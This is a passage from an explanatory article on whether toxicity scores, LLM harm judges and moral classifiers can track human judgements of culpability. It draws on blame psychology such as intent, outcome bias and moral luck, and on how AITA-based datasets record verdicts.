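# Can automated moral classifiers track human judgements of culpability, and why do aggregate harm scores fail to?

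## What do harm scores measure, and what does culpability ask?

Culpability, or blameworthiness, is the degree to which a person deserves blame for something they did or failed to do. Courts, employers and families all have to judge it. Over the past decade, software has begun to produce numbers that look as if they might help. Some systems score how toxic a comment is, and others score how much harm a chatbot's answer could do. Moral classifiers are models that researchers have trained or prompted to label described conduct as right, wrong or blameworthy. Whether any of these outputs can replace a judgement of blame depends first on what it measures.

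Mara and her brother are getting out of a car, and he has annoyed her all the way home. She sees his fingers on the door frame and slams the door on them, breaking two. In another version of the story, Mara checks that the frame is clear and pushes the door shut, but her brother has forgotten his phone and reaches back for it at the last moment. The door still breaks two of his fingers.

Harm severity is the same in both stories. It measures how bad the outcome was for those affected, regardless of who caused it or why. Causal responsibility is also the same, because Mara shut the door each time and the fingers would not have been injured if she had left it open. The stories differ in wrongness, which is a property of the act. It is wrong to slam a door on someone's hand, but not to close a door after checking the frame. The stories also differ in blame, which attaches to the person. Almost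 anyone would blame Mara heavily for the first injury and hardly at all for the second.

In these two stories wrongness and blame change together, so separating them takes another variation. If Mara were four years old and slammed the door on purpose, the act would still be wrong, but few people would hold her to account as they would an adult. If the adult Mara slammed the door on purpose and her brother snatched his hand away in time, the severity of the harm would fall to zero, but much of the blame would remain.

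A blame judgement is someone's rating or verdict of how much an agent is to blame, which can differ from how much blame the agent deserves. Mara's brother, for example, may well blame her for the accident that hurt his hand, even if she doesn't deserve it. A wrongness judgement is someone's rating of the act. Researchers can collect thousands of judgements of both kinds, but they have no instrument that measures desert directly. "Accuracy" in this field therefore nearly always means agreement with what some group of people said.

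Criminal codes in the United States usually turn these distinctions into four grades of culpability. A person acts purposely if she aims at the result, and knowingly if she is practically certain that it will follow. She acts recklessly if she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it, and negligently if she is unaware of such a risk but ought to have noticed it. Mara could break the same two fingers in any of these four ways, and her grade would depend on her state of mind and the care she owed, not on the number of broken fingers. Some offences carry strict liability, meaning that the result is enough whatever the defendant had in mind, and a harm score used as a measure of blame would treat every case this way.

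Much of the research on blame in text draws on r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum where a narrator describes a conflict and readers judge the narrator's conduct. Readers choose one of five codes, which assign fault but don't measure the injury. YTA means the narrator is at fault, NTA the other party, ESH both, and NAH neither, while INFO means the account leaves out too much to decide. If Mara posted the two door stories there, readers would presumably answer YTA to the first and NAH to the second.

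### How a toxicity score is made

A toxicity score is an estimate of how rude, abusive or hostile a text is. The best-known source is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Perspective also scores text for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language.

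The service still runs, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no help with moving to another tool. Its influence will continue after that. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Researchers used it to filter language models' training data in 29 of these papers and to grade the models' output in 61.

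Crowdworkers first read a comment and say whether it is toxic. The share who answer yes becomes the comment's target value, so a comment that 8 of 10 raters call toxic has a target of 0.8 (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023, *Critical Perspectives*). Training then adjusts a neural network's parameters until its outputs come close to the targets across a large collection of comments. For a new comment, the network returns a number between 0 and 1 for each attribute, such as toxicity. According to Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the first models, the toxicity model scores text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic.

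Perspective has been in use for nine years, but sources still disagree about what a score of 0.8 means. Its documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, treats the score as a probability. If "You are an idiot" scores 0.8, then 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues say that 0.8 expresses the model's confidence on the assumption that half of all comments are toxic, and deny that it corresponds to agreement among annotators, severity, or how common toxic comments are. The assumption comes from the dataset Jigsaw used to normalise the scores, which was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real forum. Under either reading, the score does not measure the amount of harm. People are more likely to call a comment toxic if it scores 0.9 than if it scores 0.6, but the higher-scoring comment need not have hurt anyone more.

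The labels also have problems. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions let annotators mark a comment on either ground alone. Raters also differ from one another. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that people who had experienced harassment were more likely to rate comments as toxic. Even participants who agreed that a comment was toxic disagreed over whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. That disagreement may matter little for detecting toxicity, but it matters for judging blame because threatening someone and insulting them are different acts.

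Perspective's input is also limited to a short text, with no information about the speaker, the target, their relationship or what came before in the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues report that the system scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that the published documentation omits. A long AITA post therefore gets a score based only on its opening. If Mara explains in her fourth paragraph that her brother reached back for his phone, her explanation does not affect the score.

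Detoxify, an open-source package from the company Unitary, is the usual alternative, and it also draws on Jigsaw's work. Unitary trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions and validated it with the competitions' measures. The basic measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. One version of Detoxify is meant to penalise harmless mentions of identity groups less. Its final evaluation score combines the overall AUC with AUCs for comments about particular groups, according to Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* The model card, Hugging Face's *unbiased toxic roberta*, lists 0.936 for Detoxify against 0.947 for the best competition entry. This is a good result, and it establishes that the model ranks comments much as the raters in Jigsaw's data did.

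In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, Unitary's developers acknowledge that profanity and insults nearly always raise their model's toxicity score, whatever the writer's intent or tone. The model gives the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a score of 99.7 percent, although it insults only an essay.

Perspective has had the same weakness and the opposite one. Piedras and colleagues wrote 250 short sentences to test the version then in service. It flagged all 18 of their harmless sentences that contained a swearword. But it gave only 22.9% to a leering compliment about a woman's dress, which the three researchers rated at 85%, and 11.6% to a blackmailer's offer to keep a secret in return for obedience. The researchers had screened many of the sentences in advance for low Perspective scores, so these results can't be used as an error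 rate. They do indicate that this sort of score can miss conduct such as blackmail, which is extremely culpable even though blackmailers have good reason to stay polite.

*Redefining Toxicity* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) follows an earlier scheme in sorting existing definitions of toxicity into four families. These define toxic speech by the harm it does, the hateful ideas it conveys, its derogatory vocabulary, or the injury it does to the dignity of the people it targets. As they stand, none of the four depends on what the speaker knew or intended. The paper instead defines toxic speech as speech that causes stress by contradicting accepted norms in its context, and estimates toxicity from the proportion of replies to a post that are negative.

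Berezin and colleagues deliberately move further from blame by defining toxicity in terms of the distress a message causes. In one of their illustrations, somebody sends a vicious message in Chinese to a person who cannot read Chinese, and it counts as low in toxicity because it distresses no one. In another, a flirtatious joke that the speaker believes is harmless counts as toxic if the recipient takes it as a violation. They grant that intent matters as part of the context but hold that it is insufficient alone. The proposal is coherent as a measure of distress, but most people would find the first speaker more culpable than the second.

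### Several scores into one

A moderation service returns several scores. OpenAI's scores text in thirteen fixed categories, including violence and harassment, but gives no overall toxicity score. Researchers who want one number have to construct it, and the quickest way is to keep only the highest score. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) did this in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, a study of political tweets. Under their rule, a text that scores 0.70 for violence, 0.10 for harassment and 0.02 for each of the other eleven categories gets a score of 0.70. This is already an aggregate harm score, a single number that combines several harm categories or ratings, whether by a sum, an average or a maximum.

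Harm judges are a newer approach. A developer gives a large language model a text and a written rubric defining what counts as harm, then asks for a rating. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies this approach to medical answers. One model answered 3,000 questions from medical examinations and research abstracts, producing 2,849 usable answers. Five models acting as "jurors", including the one that had written the answers, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions of harm, with a separate prompt for each dimension.

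For each dimension the system takes the median, the middle one of the five scores. The choice guards against an erratic juror. If four jurors give 0.1 and the fifth gives 0.6, the mean doubles to 0.2 and the median stays at 0.1. The composite score S is then a weighted sum of the seven medians:

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₇m₇

Here m₁ is the median on the first dimension and w₁ its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose that the jurors score an answer 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 for informational harm, which covers factual errors and fabricated evidence. The median is 0.5. With invented medians for the other dimensions and the paper's actual weights, the sum comes out like this:

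| Dimension | Weight | Median | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Social | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| Autonomy | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.030 |
| Psychological | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Economic | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Privacy | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| Epistemic | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| **Composite S** | 1.00 | | **0.185** |

The answer counts as Critical even though its composite looks mild on a scale that runs to 1. A separate rule assigns that label to any answer with a median of 0.4 or more on at least one dimension, whatever its composite. An answer with a median of 0.3 on all seven dimensions would have a higher composite, 0.30, but would not be labelled Critical. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa are aware of this. They describe S as a reporting summary, useful for ranking answers, and do not use it to decide the verdict.

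The rule has had little validation. It marked as Critical 13.4% of the answers to MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and 2.9% of the answers to PubMedQA, a set built on research abstracts. No physician labelled the answers, so it is unknown whether 13.4% of the MedQA answers were clinically unsafe, as the paper acknowledges. The weights are based on expert judgement, not outcome data. The prompt also told the jurors that scores up to 0.5 were acceptable, while the rule treats 0.4 as unacceptable. The jurors used the scale very differently. One gave almost only 0, 0.2 and 0.5, while another used 28 distinct values.

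Better calibration would not change what the score measures. Each juror receives the question, the answer and the criteria for one dimension, and those criteria concern the answer's content and likely effects, such as false reassurance or unnecessary tests. These are sensible things to rate in a chatbot's answer, but they are not enough to judge a human doctor's culpability. One doctor might invent a dosage to hide her ignorance, while another copies the same figure from a standard reference book that contains a misprint. If both tell their patients the same sentence, jurors who see only that sentence have no grounds for scoring the two doctors differently.

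### Agreement between tools

The tools agree with one another fairly well. Habibi and colleagues applied three of them to a sample of five million US political tweets. The scores from Perspective and Detoxify had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. The correlation between Perspective and the highest of the OpenAI category scores was 0.72.

Some of the 0.85 agreement reflects shared origins, since Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data. The 0.72 is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that the tools respond to something in common in the text. It gives no reason to think they are measuring blame, because all three received only a tweet, with no information about what its author intended, knew or owed to anyone, and the comparison included no human judgement of the author's fault.

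They can also agree because they miss the same things. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested moderation tools on harmful requests to chatbots, and harmful answers from them, in the technical language of finance, medicine and law. One request asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request seeks help with misleading people, but it contains no rude words. The paper reports F1, which reaches 100% only when a tool catches every harmful item and raises no false alarms. Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service all scored between 0.3% and 0.6%. WildGuard, a language model trained to moderate chatbot conversations, scored 84.4% on the requests and 77.4% on the answers.

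GPT-4o wrote the harmful requests, and human experts checked the labels only for finance, but faulty labels are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Most likely, the three older services respond mainly to wording, and the wording here was inoffensive.

Perspective's toxicity scores match human judgements of incivility poorly, even though incivility is much closer to toxicity than blame is. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison of the scores with human coding of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The F1 never rose above 33%, whatever cut-off the researchers chose for calling a tweet uncivil.

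Large language models are replacing Perspective as text labellers. They interpret content much better, but their labels are still influenced by wording. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments already labelled by crowd raters. Of the comments the crowd considered non-toxic, the model flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of it. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these groups, respectively. The model labelled a friendly article recommendation toxic when it addressed "you", but harmless when the same words referred to "they".

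High overall agreement with human raters would not have exposed the fault. Yue and Vance prove that even when a labeller's agreement with the crowd is 0.9, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, its labels can show toxicity rising along a conversation where the human labels show it falling. Whether this happens depends on which items the labeller gets wrong. Likewise, a classifier of blame could match most human verdicts and still fail on nearly all the cases where an excuse decides the verdict.

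The scores in this field therefore apply to different things. Perspective and Detoxify score the wording of a text, while a harm judge scores its content or possible consequences. Culpability applies to a person for something they did, and a text is at most evidence about it.

Suppose a person in each of the door stories writes down what happened. In the first, Mara calmly writes that she saw her brother's fingers on the frame and shut the door. In the second, the injury was an accident, but her furious brother writes a paragraph of obscenities about her. Based on what Unitary and Piedras and colleagues report, his paragraph should get a high toxicity score and hers a low one, although she has confessed to injuring him deliberately and his injury was accidental. A harm judge with a rubric for physical injury would rate the confession as more serious than a toxicity classifier would, but it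 could also correctly give both accounts the same score, since two fingers are broken in each. A reader could not judge Mara's culpability from either kind of score without going back to the stories to find out whether she saw the hand.

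## What makes people blame someone more or less?

Whether Mara saw her brother's hand is a fact about her mind, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how much such facts affect blame. They usually use vignettes, short invented stories in which they vary one fact at a time and ask people to rate the agent. The facts about an agent that affect blame are called attribution dimensions, and they include intention, foreknowledge, control and obligation. Researchers broadly agree on that list, but they disagree about how people combine the facts and whether people sometimes decide to blame first and then interpret the facts to fit.

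### The sculpture class

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008). Jenny is taking a sculpture class and has to weld pieces of metal with a partner. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to weld the metal. She believes either that heat will travel down the metal and burn the hand, or that the weld will cause no injury. The heat then either burns the partner's hand, or the partner happens to let go in time. Combining desire, belief and consequence gives eight versions. In one, Jenny wants to burn her partner and does, even though she doesn't believe that the weld will do it.

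Cushman wrote eight stories on this plan, which made 64 texts. Each participant read one version of each story. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the agent's behaviour was, and another 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved, both on a scale from 1 to 7. In a second experiment, two more groups of 160 rated whether the behaviour was permissible and how much punishment the agent should get. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each fact explained.

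| Judgement | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

These shares come from squared differences, which makes the gaps look larger than they are. If we take square roots, we find that Jenny's belief changed the average blame rating about one and a half times as much as the burn did, and the average wrongness rating about four and a half times as much. Cushman also averaged the roughly twenty ratings of each text before the analysis, which removed most of the disagreement between individuals. The figures therefore describe what changes a typical rating, not how well three facts would predict one person's rating.

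People's belief that they would cause harm affected all four judgements more than their desire to cause it. Cushman finds this intuitive: it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisoned, even if you wish the guest no harm, but not wrong to serve one you hope is poisoned if you don't believe at all that it is.

The three facts also affected blame almost independently. Jenny's state of mind mattered about as much when her partner let go as when the hand burned. People blamed her for trying and failing, though less than for succeeding, and they blamed her slightly for a burn she neither wanted nor expected. This was a surprise because older theories treated causing harm as a precondition of blame, which implied that her state of mind should matter only when the hand burned.

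The consequence explained nearly as much of people's punishment judgements as of their blame judgements. Punishment can't mean mere causation, as "blame" can when people blame the rain for a cancelled picnic, which suggests that this second meaning isn't the main reason the consequence affected blame.

Cushman proposes that two mental processes compete. In one, people start with a harm and look for the person who caused it. In the other, they start with an act and consider the state of mind behind it. Judgements of wrongness depend almost wholly on the second process, while judgements of blame depend on both.

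To test for competition, Cushman rewrote the stories so that the partner was always burned, but in half of them from picking up a different piece of hot metal. Whether Jenny caused the burn now explained 56% of the variation in blame and 6% in wrongness. People also blamed a failed attacker less when something else harmed the victim than when the victim stayed unharmed.

Another story isolates that effect. A runner named Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version nothing happens. In the other, the rival dies because the salad already contains hazelnuts, to which he really is allergic. Brown does the same thing in both versions, yet 34.5% of the 200 people who read about the death gave him no prison time, against 19.5% of the 200 who read the harmless version. In a second sample of 200 people, the figures were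 45% and 16%. Cushman calls this blame blocking, because finding an innocent cause for the death stops some people from considering what Brown tried to do. Few people, if any, would defend this as a principle. The result comes from a single pair of stories, and people who did impose a sentence chose similar ones in both versions.

In *Moral judgment as information processing*, Guglielmo (2015) criticises the model for treating causation and consequence as one input, because the rewritten stories show that they have different effects. He also notes that the vignettes state what the agent believed and wanted. Outside the laboratory, people have to infer this, and may do so partly from the harm.

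### Cause, intention, and then two different routes

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) breaks the judgement into more steps. In its path model, people work through a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question. Suppose a hospital patient receives ten times the correct dose of a drug.

1. People notice that something has happened that violates a norm.
2. They ask whether a person caused it. If an infusion pump failed with no human error behind it, they may be upset, but they have no one to blame.
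3. If a nurse caused it, they ask whether she did so intentionally.
4. If she did, they ask for her reasons, which can make the act better or worse.
5. If she did not, they ask whether she had a duty to prevent the overdose, and then whether she could have. That requires both that she could have foreseen it and that she was physically able to stop it.

The distinctive claim is that, after the third step, blame depends on different things for intentional and unintentional harm. A good reason can excuse an intentional injury. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) gives the example of a father who hurts his daughter by pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. A nurse who unknowingly gives an overdose has no reasons for doing so, so her blame depends on whether checking the dose was her job and whether the label was legible.

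People usually follow this order, but not always. When they hear about a school shooting, they judge cause and intention at once, and don't wait to hear whether the reasons might justify it. They usually consider duty before capacity because duty takes less information to judge. A job title may establish the duty, while capacity depends on what the person knew and had available.

Some steps of the model have more evidence than others. The finding that people blame intentional harm more than unintentional harm is among the best supported in the field, and Malle and colleagues cite evidence for it in children as young as five and in samples outside the West. Capacity also has good support. In one experiment they describe, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to seat belts as a precaution. They concede that direct evidence on obligation is sparse, because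 the agent in most vignettes plainly had the duty in question. The few studies that vary obligation find that people higher in a hierarchy are blamed more for the same bad result. As of 2014, only the laboratory that proposed the model had tested it as a whole.

People may blame Jenny for an accidental burn simply because she caused it, as Cushman's account holds. On the path model, they may instead be blaming her for negligence, because they think anyone who welds ought to know that metal conducts heat. Responses to the sculpture vignette cannot show which explanation is right, because readers are told what Jenny believed but not what she should have known.

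Malle and colleagues also explain why blame is a more demanding judgement than wrongness. People rarely call an act morally wrong unless it was intentional. When Malle drew 100 uses of "morally wrong" at random from a large collection of American English, only one referred to conduct that was arguably unintentional. Blame can damage the person blamed, so other people expect the blamer to have grounds. Someone can call an act wrong without being able to explain why, but most listeners would think it unfair to say that a man deserves blame and then decline to explain. Much the same objection applies to a classifier that returns a blame rating without reasons.

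### When the wish to blame comes first

In both models so far, people gather facts and then assign blame. Alicke (2000) argues in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* that blame also influences how people assess the facts.

Alicke's account starts from personal control, which depends on whether the person freely chose the behaviour, how much the behaviour contributed to the result, and whether the person wanted and foresaw that result. The more control someone had, the more people blame them, and a constraint such as an epileptic seizure reduces both control and blame. This much is compatible with Malle and colleagues' account. But Alicke adds that people react emotionally to the event and the person almost at once, and that a negative reaction leads to what he calls blame validation. They then exaggerate how much control the person had, accept weaker evidence, or look for facts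 that support the verdict they already favour. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) restates this as revising the evidence to fit an initial hypothesis of blame.

The best-known test, in Alicke's *Culpable Causation* (1992), predates the theory. Alicke gave 174 students a story about John, who hits another car at a junction while driving at about 40 miles per hour in a 30 zone. Half read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and the other half that he was hurrying home to hide a vial of cocaine. In every version, a second factor, such as spilled oil on the road, also contributed to the accident. The students then completed a sentence naming the primary cause of the accident. John was named by 43 of the 87 who read about the present and 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine.

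What John meant to hide cannot have changed his braking distance. It can reasonably affect blame, since the path model lets bad reasons aggravate an intentional act and he was speeding intentionally. More surprisingly, it also changed judgements of cause, which people are supposed to settle before they consider reasons. The size of that effect is uncertain. When asked to name one primary cause, some students may have thought they were being asked who was to blame. When they rated John's causal role from 0 to 10, the cocaine raised the average only from 5.7 to 6.5. The wish to blame therefore seems to influence how people read the facts without fully determining it.

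Political loyalty can have a similar effect. A review by Kupfer and colleagues describes an experiment on strong partisans in the United States. Learning that a violation was accidental, or that the person had a good reason for it, reduced blame less when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side.

Dyadic morality is a more general theory of what makes anything seem wrong. Its proponents hold that people understand every wrong through a template with two roles, an agent who acts intentionally and a vulnerable patient who suffers. If one role is empty, people tend to fill it by looking for a culprit behind a disaster, or for a victim of conduct that seems to hurt nobody. Opponents think that disloyalty, disrespect for authority and impurity can be wrong without any harm, and Guglielmo considers the question unresolved.

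Jenny's failed attempt is a useful test of dyadic morality because people blame her even though nobody suffers. A defender of the theory can reply that people picture the burn she was trying to cause. That is plausible, but it means the harm that matters is one she planned rather than one that happened. Dyadic morality can be used to argue for scoring harm, but its template requires an agent's mind as much as a victim's pain.

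### Newer tests

Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2024), in *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, repeated Cushman's comparison with many more stories. They analysed ratings from 144 psychology students in France, nearly all women. Each student read 60 stories in blocks of ten, rating wrongness in some blocks and blame in others, from 0 to 6. For each story, students rated the agent once after learning whether the agent expected to do harm, and again after learning what happened and who caused it.

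The effect sizes are in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. In the second rating, intent had an effect of 1.68, causation 0.61 and outcome 0.53. The effect of intent was about three times as large as either of the others, which fits the earlier work. Outcome still had a clear effect even though the students had already committed to a rating without it.

The difference between wrongness and blame nearly disappeared. Causing the harm raised blame by 0.98 points and wrongness by 0.82, a gap that was barely statistically significant. A harmful outcome raised blame by 0.83 and wrongness by 0.73, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both gaps are far smaller than Cushman's figures of 22% and 3% would suggest.

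The studies' designs may explain some of this. Gaboriaud and colleagues asked the same students for both ratings, and they acknowledge that people who answer two similar questions in turn may start treating them as one. Cushman used separate groups but only eight stories. Until a study combines separate groups with a large set of stories, the claim that outcomes don't affect judgements of wrongness is much less secure than the claim that intent matters more than outcome. Outcomes may therefore still influence the labels in a dataset whose annotators were asked whether conduct was "wrong".

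Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) compared blame with praise in *Which Matters More*. In their first experiment, 623 people read six stories in which the protagonist had neutral or bad intentions and another person was or was not harmed. They rated how intentional the conduct was, how bad the outcome was, and how much blame the protagonist deserved. Blame was 0.70 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in rated intention and 0.26 higher for each standard deviation increase in the rated badness of the outcome, with the other rating held constant. Among 628 people given six stories about helping, praise followed the outcome more than the intention.

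The 0.70 figure relates blame to the participants' own ratings of intention, not directly to the version of the story they had read. If Alicke is right that people who want to blame see more intention, part of that figure reflects blame raising perceived intention.

Li and colleagues then changed who the victim was. Participants who judged harm to another person relied more on intention, while those who imagined themselves as the victim relied more on the outcome. This would explain why Mara's brother might blame her for an accident that a stranger would forgive. For harm to others, intention predicted blame more strongly when the outcome was minor than when it was severe.

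No fixed set of weights describes how people blame. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews a wide range of studies on when a wrongdoer's mental state affects blame. Children of about three often blame accidents as much as deliberate harm. By four or five they treat accidents as less naughty, but they still base punishment on outcomes until around seven. Between roughly 60 and 90, people become harsher on accidents again. Adults doing another mental task at the same time can still tell that a harm was accidental, but they judge it more severely. People are also more lenient with relatives and friends than with strangers.

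Kupfer and colleagues explain all this as a trade-off. Working out what someone intended takes effort and may go wrong, so people do it when the answer is useful enough, for instance because they will need to cooperate with the wrongdoer again. This account is sensible, but it could be made to fit many patterns after the fact, and they note in their review that few studies have directly tested whether closeness to a wrongdoer changes how people judge the wrongdoer's mental state. Their more specific suggestion that much of what looks like indifference to mental states may be attention to a different one, carelessness, seems better supported. Young children judge accidents more harshly when they come from a lack of care, and older adults' harsher judgements go with stronger inferences of negligence.

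The review also warns that most experiments use simple stories in which the agent's mental state is clear. Real misconduct is more ambiguous, and mental states may influence blame less there.

### Seeing one case or both

People blame someone more for a worse result, even when the result was outside the person's control. Cushman gives the example of Hal and Peter, who drink at the same bar, drive home and skid on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits a young girl. Cushman reports that in Massachusetts Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. Philosophers call this difference in blame moral luck, and psychologists who regard it as an error call it outcome bias.

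The size of the effect depends on whether the same person sees both drivers. According to Gaboriaud and colleagues, Kneer and Machery found in 2019 that outcome affected every type of judgement when separate groups read the lucky and the unlucky case. When the same people read both, outcome still affected judgements of punishment, but not of wrongness, permissibility or blame.

This is consistent with the other experiments. Cushman's participants and the French students each judged both harmful and harmless outcomes, but in different stories, so no one read two versions of Jenny's story that differed only in whether her partner let go.

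In the comparison between separate groups, nearly all of the effect on judgements other than punishment came through judgements of negligence. People who read only about the unlucky driver thought he had been more careless. That inference is often reasonable when the reader knows nothing else about the driver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all drivers are careless, and that on a given night 10 in 1,000 careless drivers hit someone, compared with 1 in 1,000 careful ones. The chance that a driver is careless then rises from 50% before a collision to 10 in 11, or about 91%, after one.

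Once readers know how careful each driver was, the girl's injury tells them nothing more about how Peter drove. Readers who see Hal and Peter side by side can easily see that the two drank and drove alike. Readers who see only Peter may have the same facts about his drinking, but they cannot compare him with Hal, so the injury still affects how careful they think he was.

Levy (2015), in *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, offers an evolutionary explanation of why outcomes affect blame so persistently. Blame helps groups deal with people who don't cooperate, so it should track bad intentions. But intentions are hidden, and wrongdoers have an incentive to pass off deliberate harm as an accident. A tendency to treat harm as a sign of a bad state of mind would therefore have been a useful shortcut. On this view, people have one standard of blame, based on the agent's state of mind,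 but they keep using harm as a crude guide to it even when better evidence is available. Levy concludes that, in their considered judgements, people should ignore the outcome once they know the agent's state of mind.

One objection to Levy's account is that moral luck also affects how people judge themselves. Peter knows exactly what was in his own mind, yet he would still feel far guiltier than Hal. Levy answers that the shortcut runs automatically, whatever else the person knows, much as an optical illusion persists even after someone has measured it. He admits the account is somewhat speculative. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, could also produce some of the same judgements.

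Some philosophers think that outcomes affect what people deserve. Skoczeń (2023), in *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, sets out their case before arguing against it. One argument is that luck also shapes people's characters and the situations they face, so if luck cancels responsibility, there may be little responsibility left. Another is that someone who takes a foreseeable risk has in a sense entered a lottery, and can hardly complain about bearing the consequences if it turns out badly.

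Skoczeń gives the example of Smith, an Indiana man who stabbed his uncle twice in the chest, then wept, dragged him into a car and raced him to hospital. Because the uncle survived, Smith could seek a lighter punishment for having renounced the crime. If the uncle had died on the way, nearly every American state would have denied Smith that defense, even though he would have done the same things to save his uncle. Skoczeń suspects that such rules survive partly because a jury sees only one version of events. Participants in her experiments (479 in total) saw the dependence on outcome as unjust.

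Like jurors, readers of AITA see one conflict with one ending, and don't see the same conduct ending harmlessly. Their verdicts are therefore likely to contain some outcome bias, and a classifier that matched them perfectly would reproduce it. This is desirable if the purpose is to predict how a forum or a jury will react, but a defect if the purpose is to help decide how an employer should treat two nurses who made the same mistake, only one of whose patients died. Most people who saw both files would presumably say that the nurses were equally to blame, and the nurse whose patient died could fairly ask for that judgement instead of the first reaction to her file alone.

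Developers could collect considered judgements by showing raters pairs of stories that differ only in outcome. Some raters may give both stories equal scores only to look consistent. Outcomes would also still affect some judgements, because in Kneer and Machery's experiments people who saw both cases still punished the unlucky agent more. A developer would have to ask about blame and punishment separately, and decide in advance which one the classifier should predict.

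## How do collections of real dilemmas record blame, and how reliable is the record?

Suppose Mara posts the story of the accident on AITA. Under the forum's rules, readers should comment with one of the codes and a short reason, and other readers vote on the comments. After 18 hours, a bot attaches the code from the highest-scoring comment to the post as the official verdict (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, 2022). Later comments and votes cannot change the verdict.

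*Morality in the mundane* (2023) gives the same top-comment rule. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) describes another, in which the bot adds up the upvotes for each code. The two rules can give opposite results. If one YTA comment has 900 votes and three NTA comments have 400 each, Mara is at fault under the first rule, but the second clears her by 1,200 to 900. The top-comment rule is probably correct, since Nguyen and colleagues cite the forum's own FAQ for the process.

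Researchers don't have to use the official verdict. They can count the codes in the comments and keep the most common one, or they can keep the share of commenters who blame the narrator. The choice matters most when readers are divided. Here are two invented posts with 200 verdicts each:

| | Divided post | Clear post |
|---|---|---|
| Comments clearing the narrator | 110 | 190 |
| Comments blaming the narrator | 90 | 10 |
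| Majority label | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| Share blaming the narrator | 45% | 5% |
| Commenters who would have to switch to reverse the label | 11 | 91 |

A 55 to 45 split and a 95 to 5 split in the poster's favor get the same label, so a classifier that answers "not at fault" is scored as correct on both. Under the forum's own rule, the more divided post could even be labeled YTA (at fault) if the most upvoted comment came from the minority who blamed the poster.

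Keeping the share of readers who blame the narrator preserves the difference between these posts, but it doesn't measure how severely they blame the narrator, because nobody on AITA says that. A model trained on shares therefore learns to predict only what proportion of readers would blame someone. For example, the share is 100% if every reader thinks Mara was slightly careless, but 50% if she did something appalling and half the readers believe her excuse.

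### Three collections

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) aims to have models predict a community's verdicts, including how divided the community would be. It uses 32,766 stories from November 2018 to April 2019, with 626,714 verdicts from comments that replied directly to the post. Each story has a count for every verdict and is labelled with the most common one. Narrators sometimes edit their posts after reading the comments, so the dataset uses the original text, which a bot had saved.

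The median story has only eight verdicts, so many of the labels are unreliable. Suppose that 55% of AITA readers would clear a narrator and 45% would blame her. If eight random readers comment, there is a 26% chance that most of them will blame her and a 26% chance of a tie. If 95% of readers would clear her, the chance that most of the eight will blame her is below 1 in 10,000.

No model could predict the accidents of who happened to comment, so a perfect score is out of reach. Lourie and colleagues estimate how high a score is possible by imagining an oracle that knows, for every story, the true proportion of readers who would give each verdict, but not which readers actually commented. They model the proportions pᵢ and the observed counts Yᵢ for story i, which has Nᵢ verdicts, as

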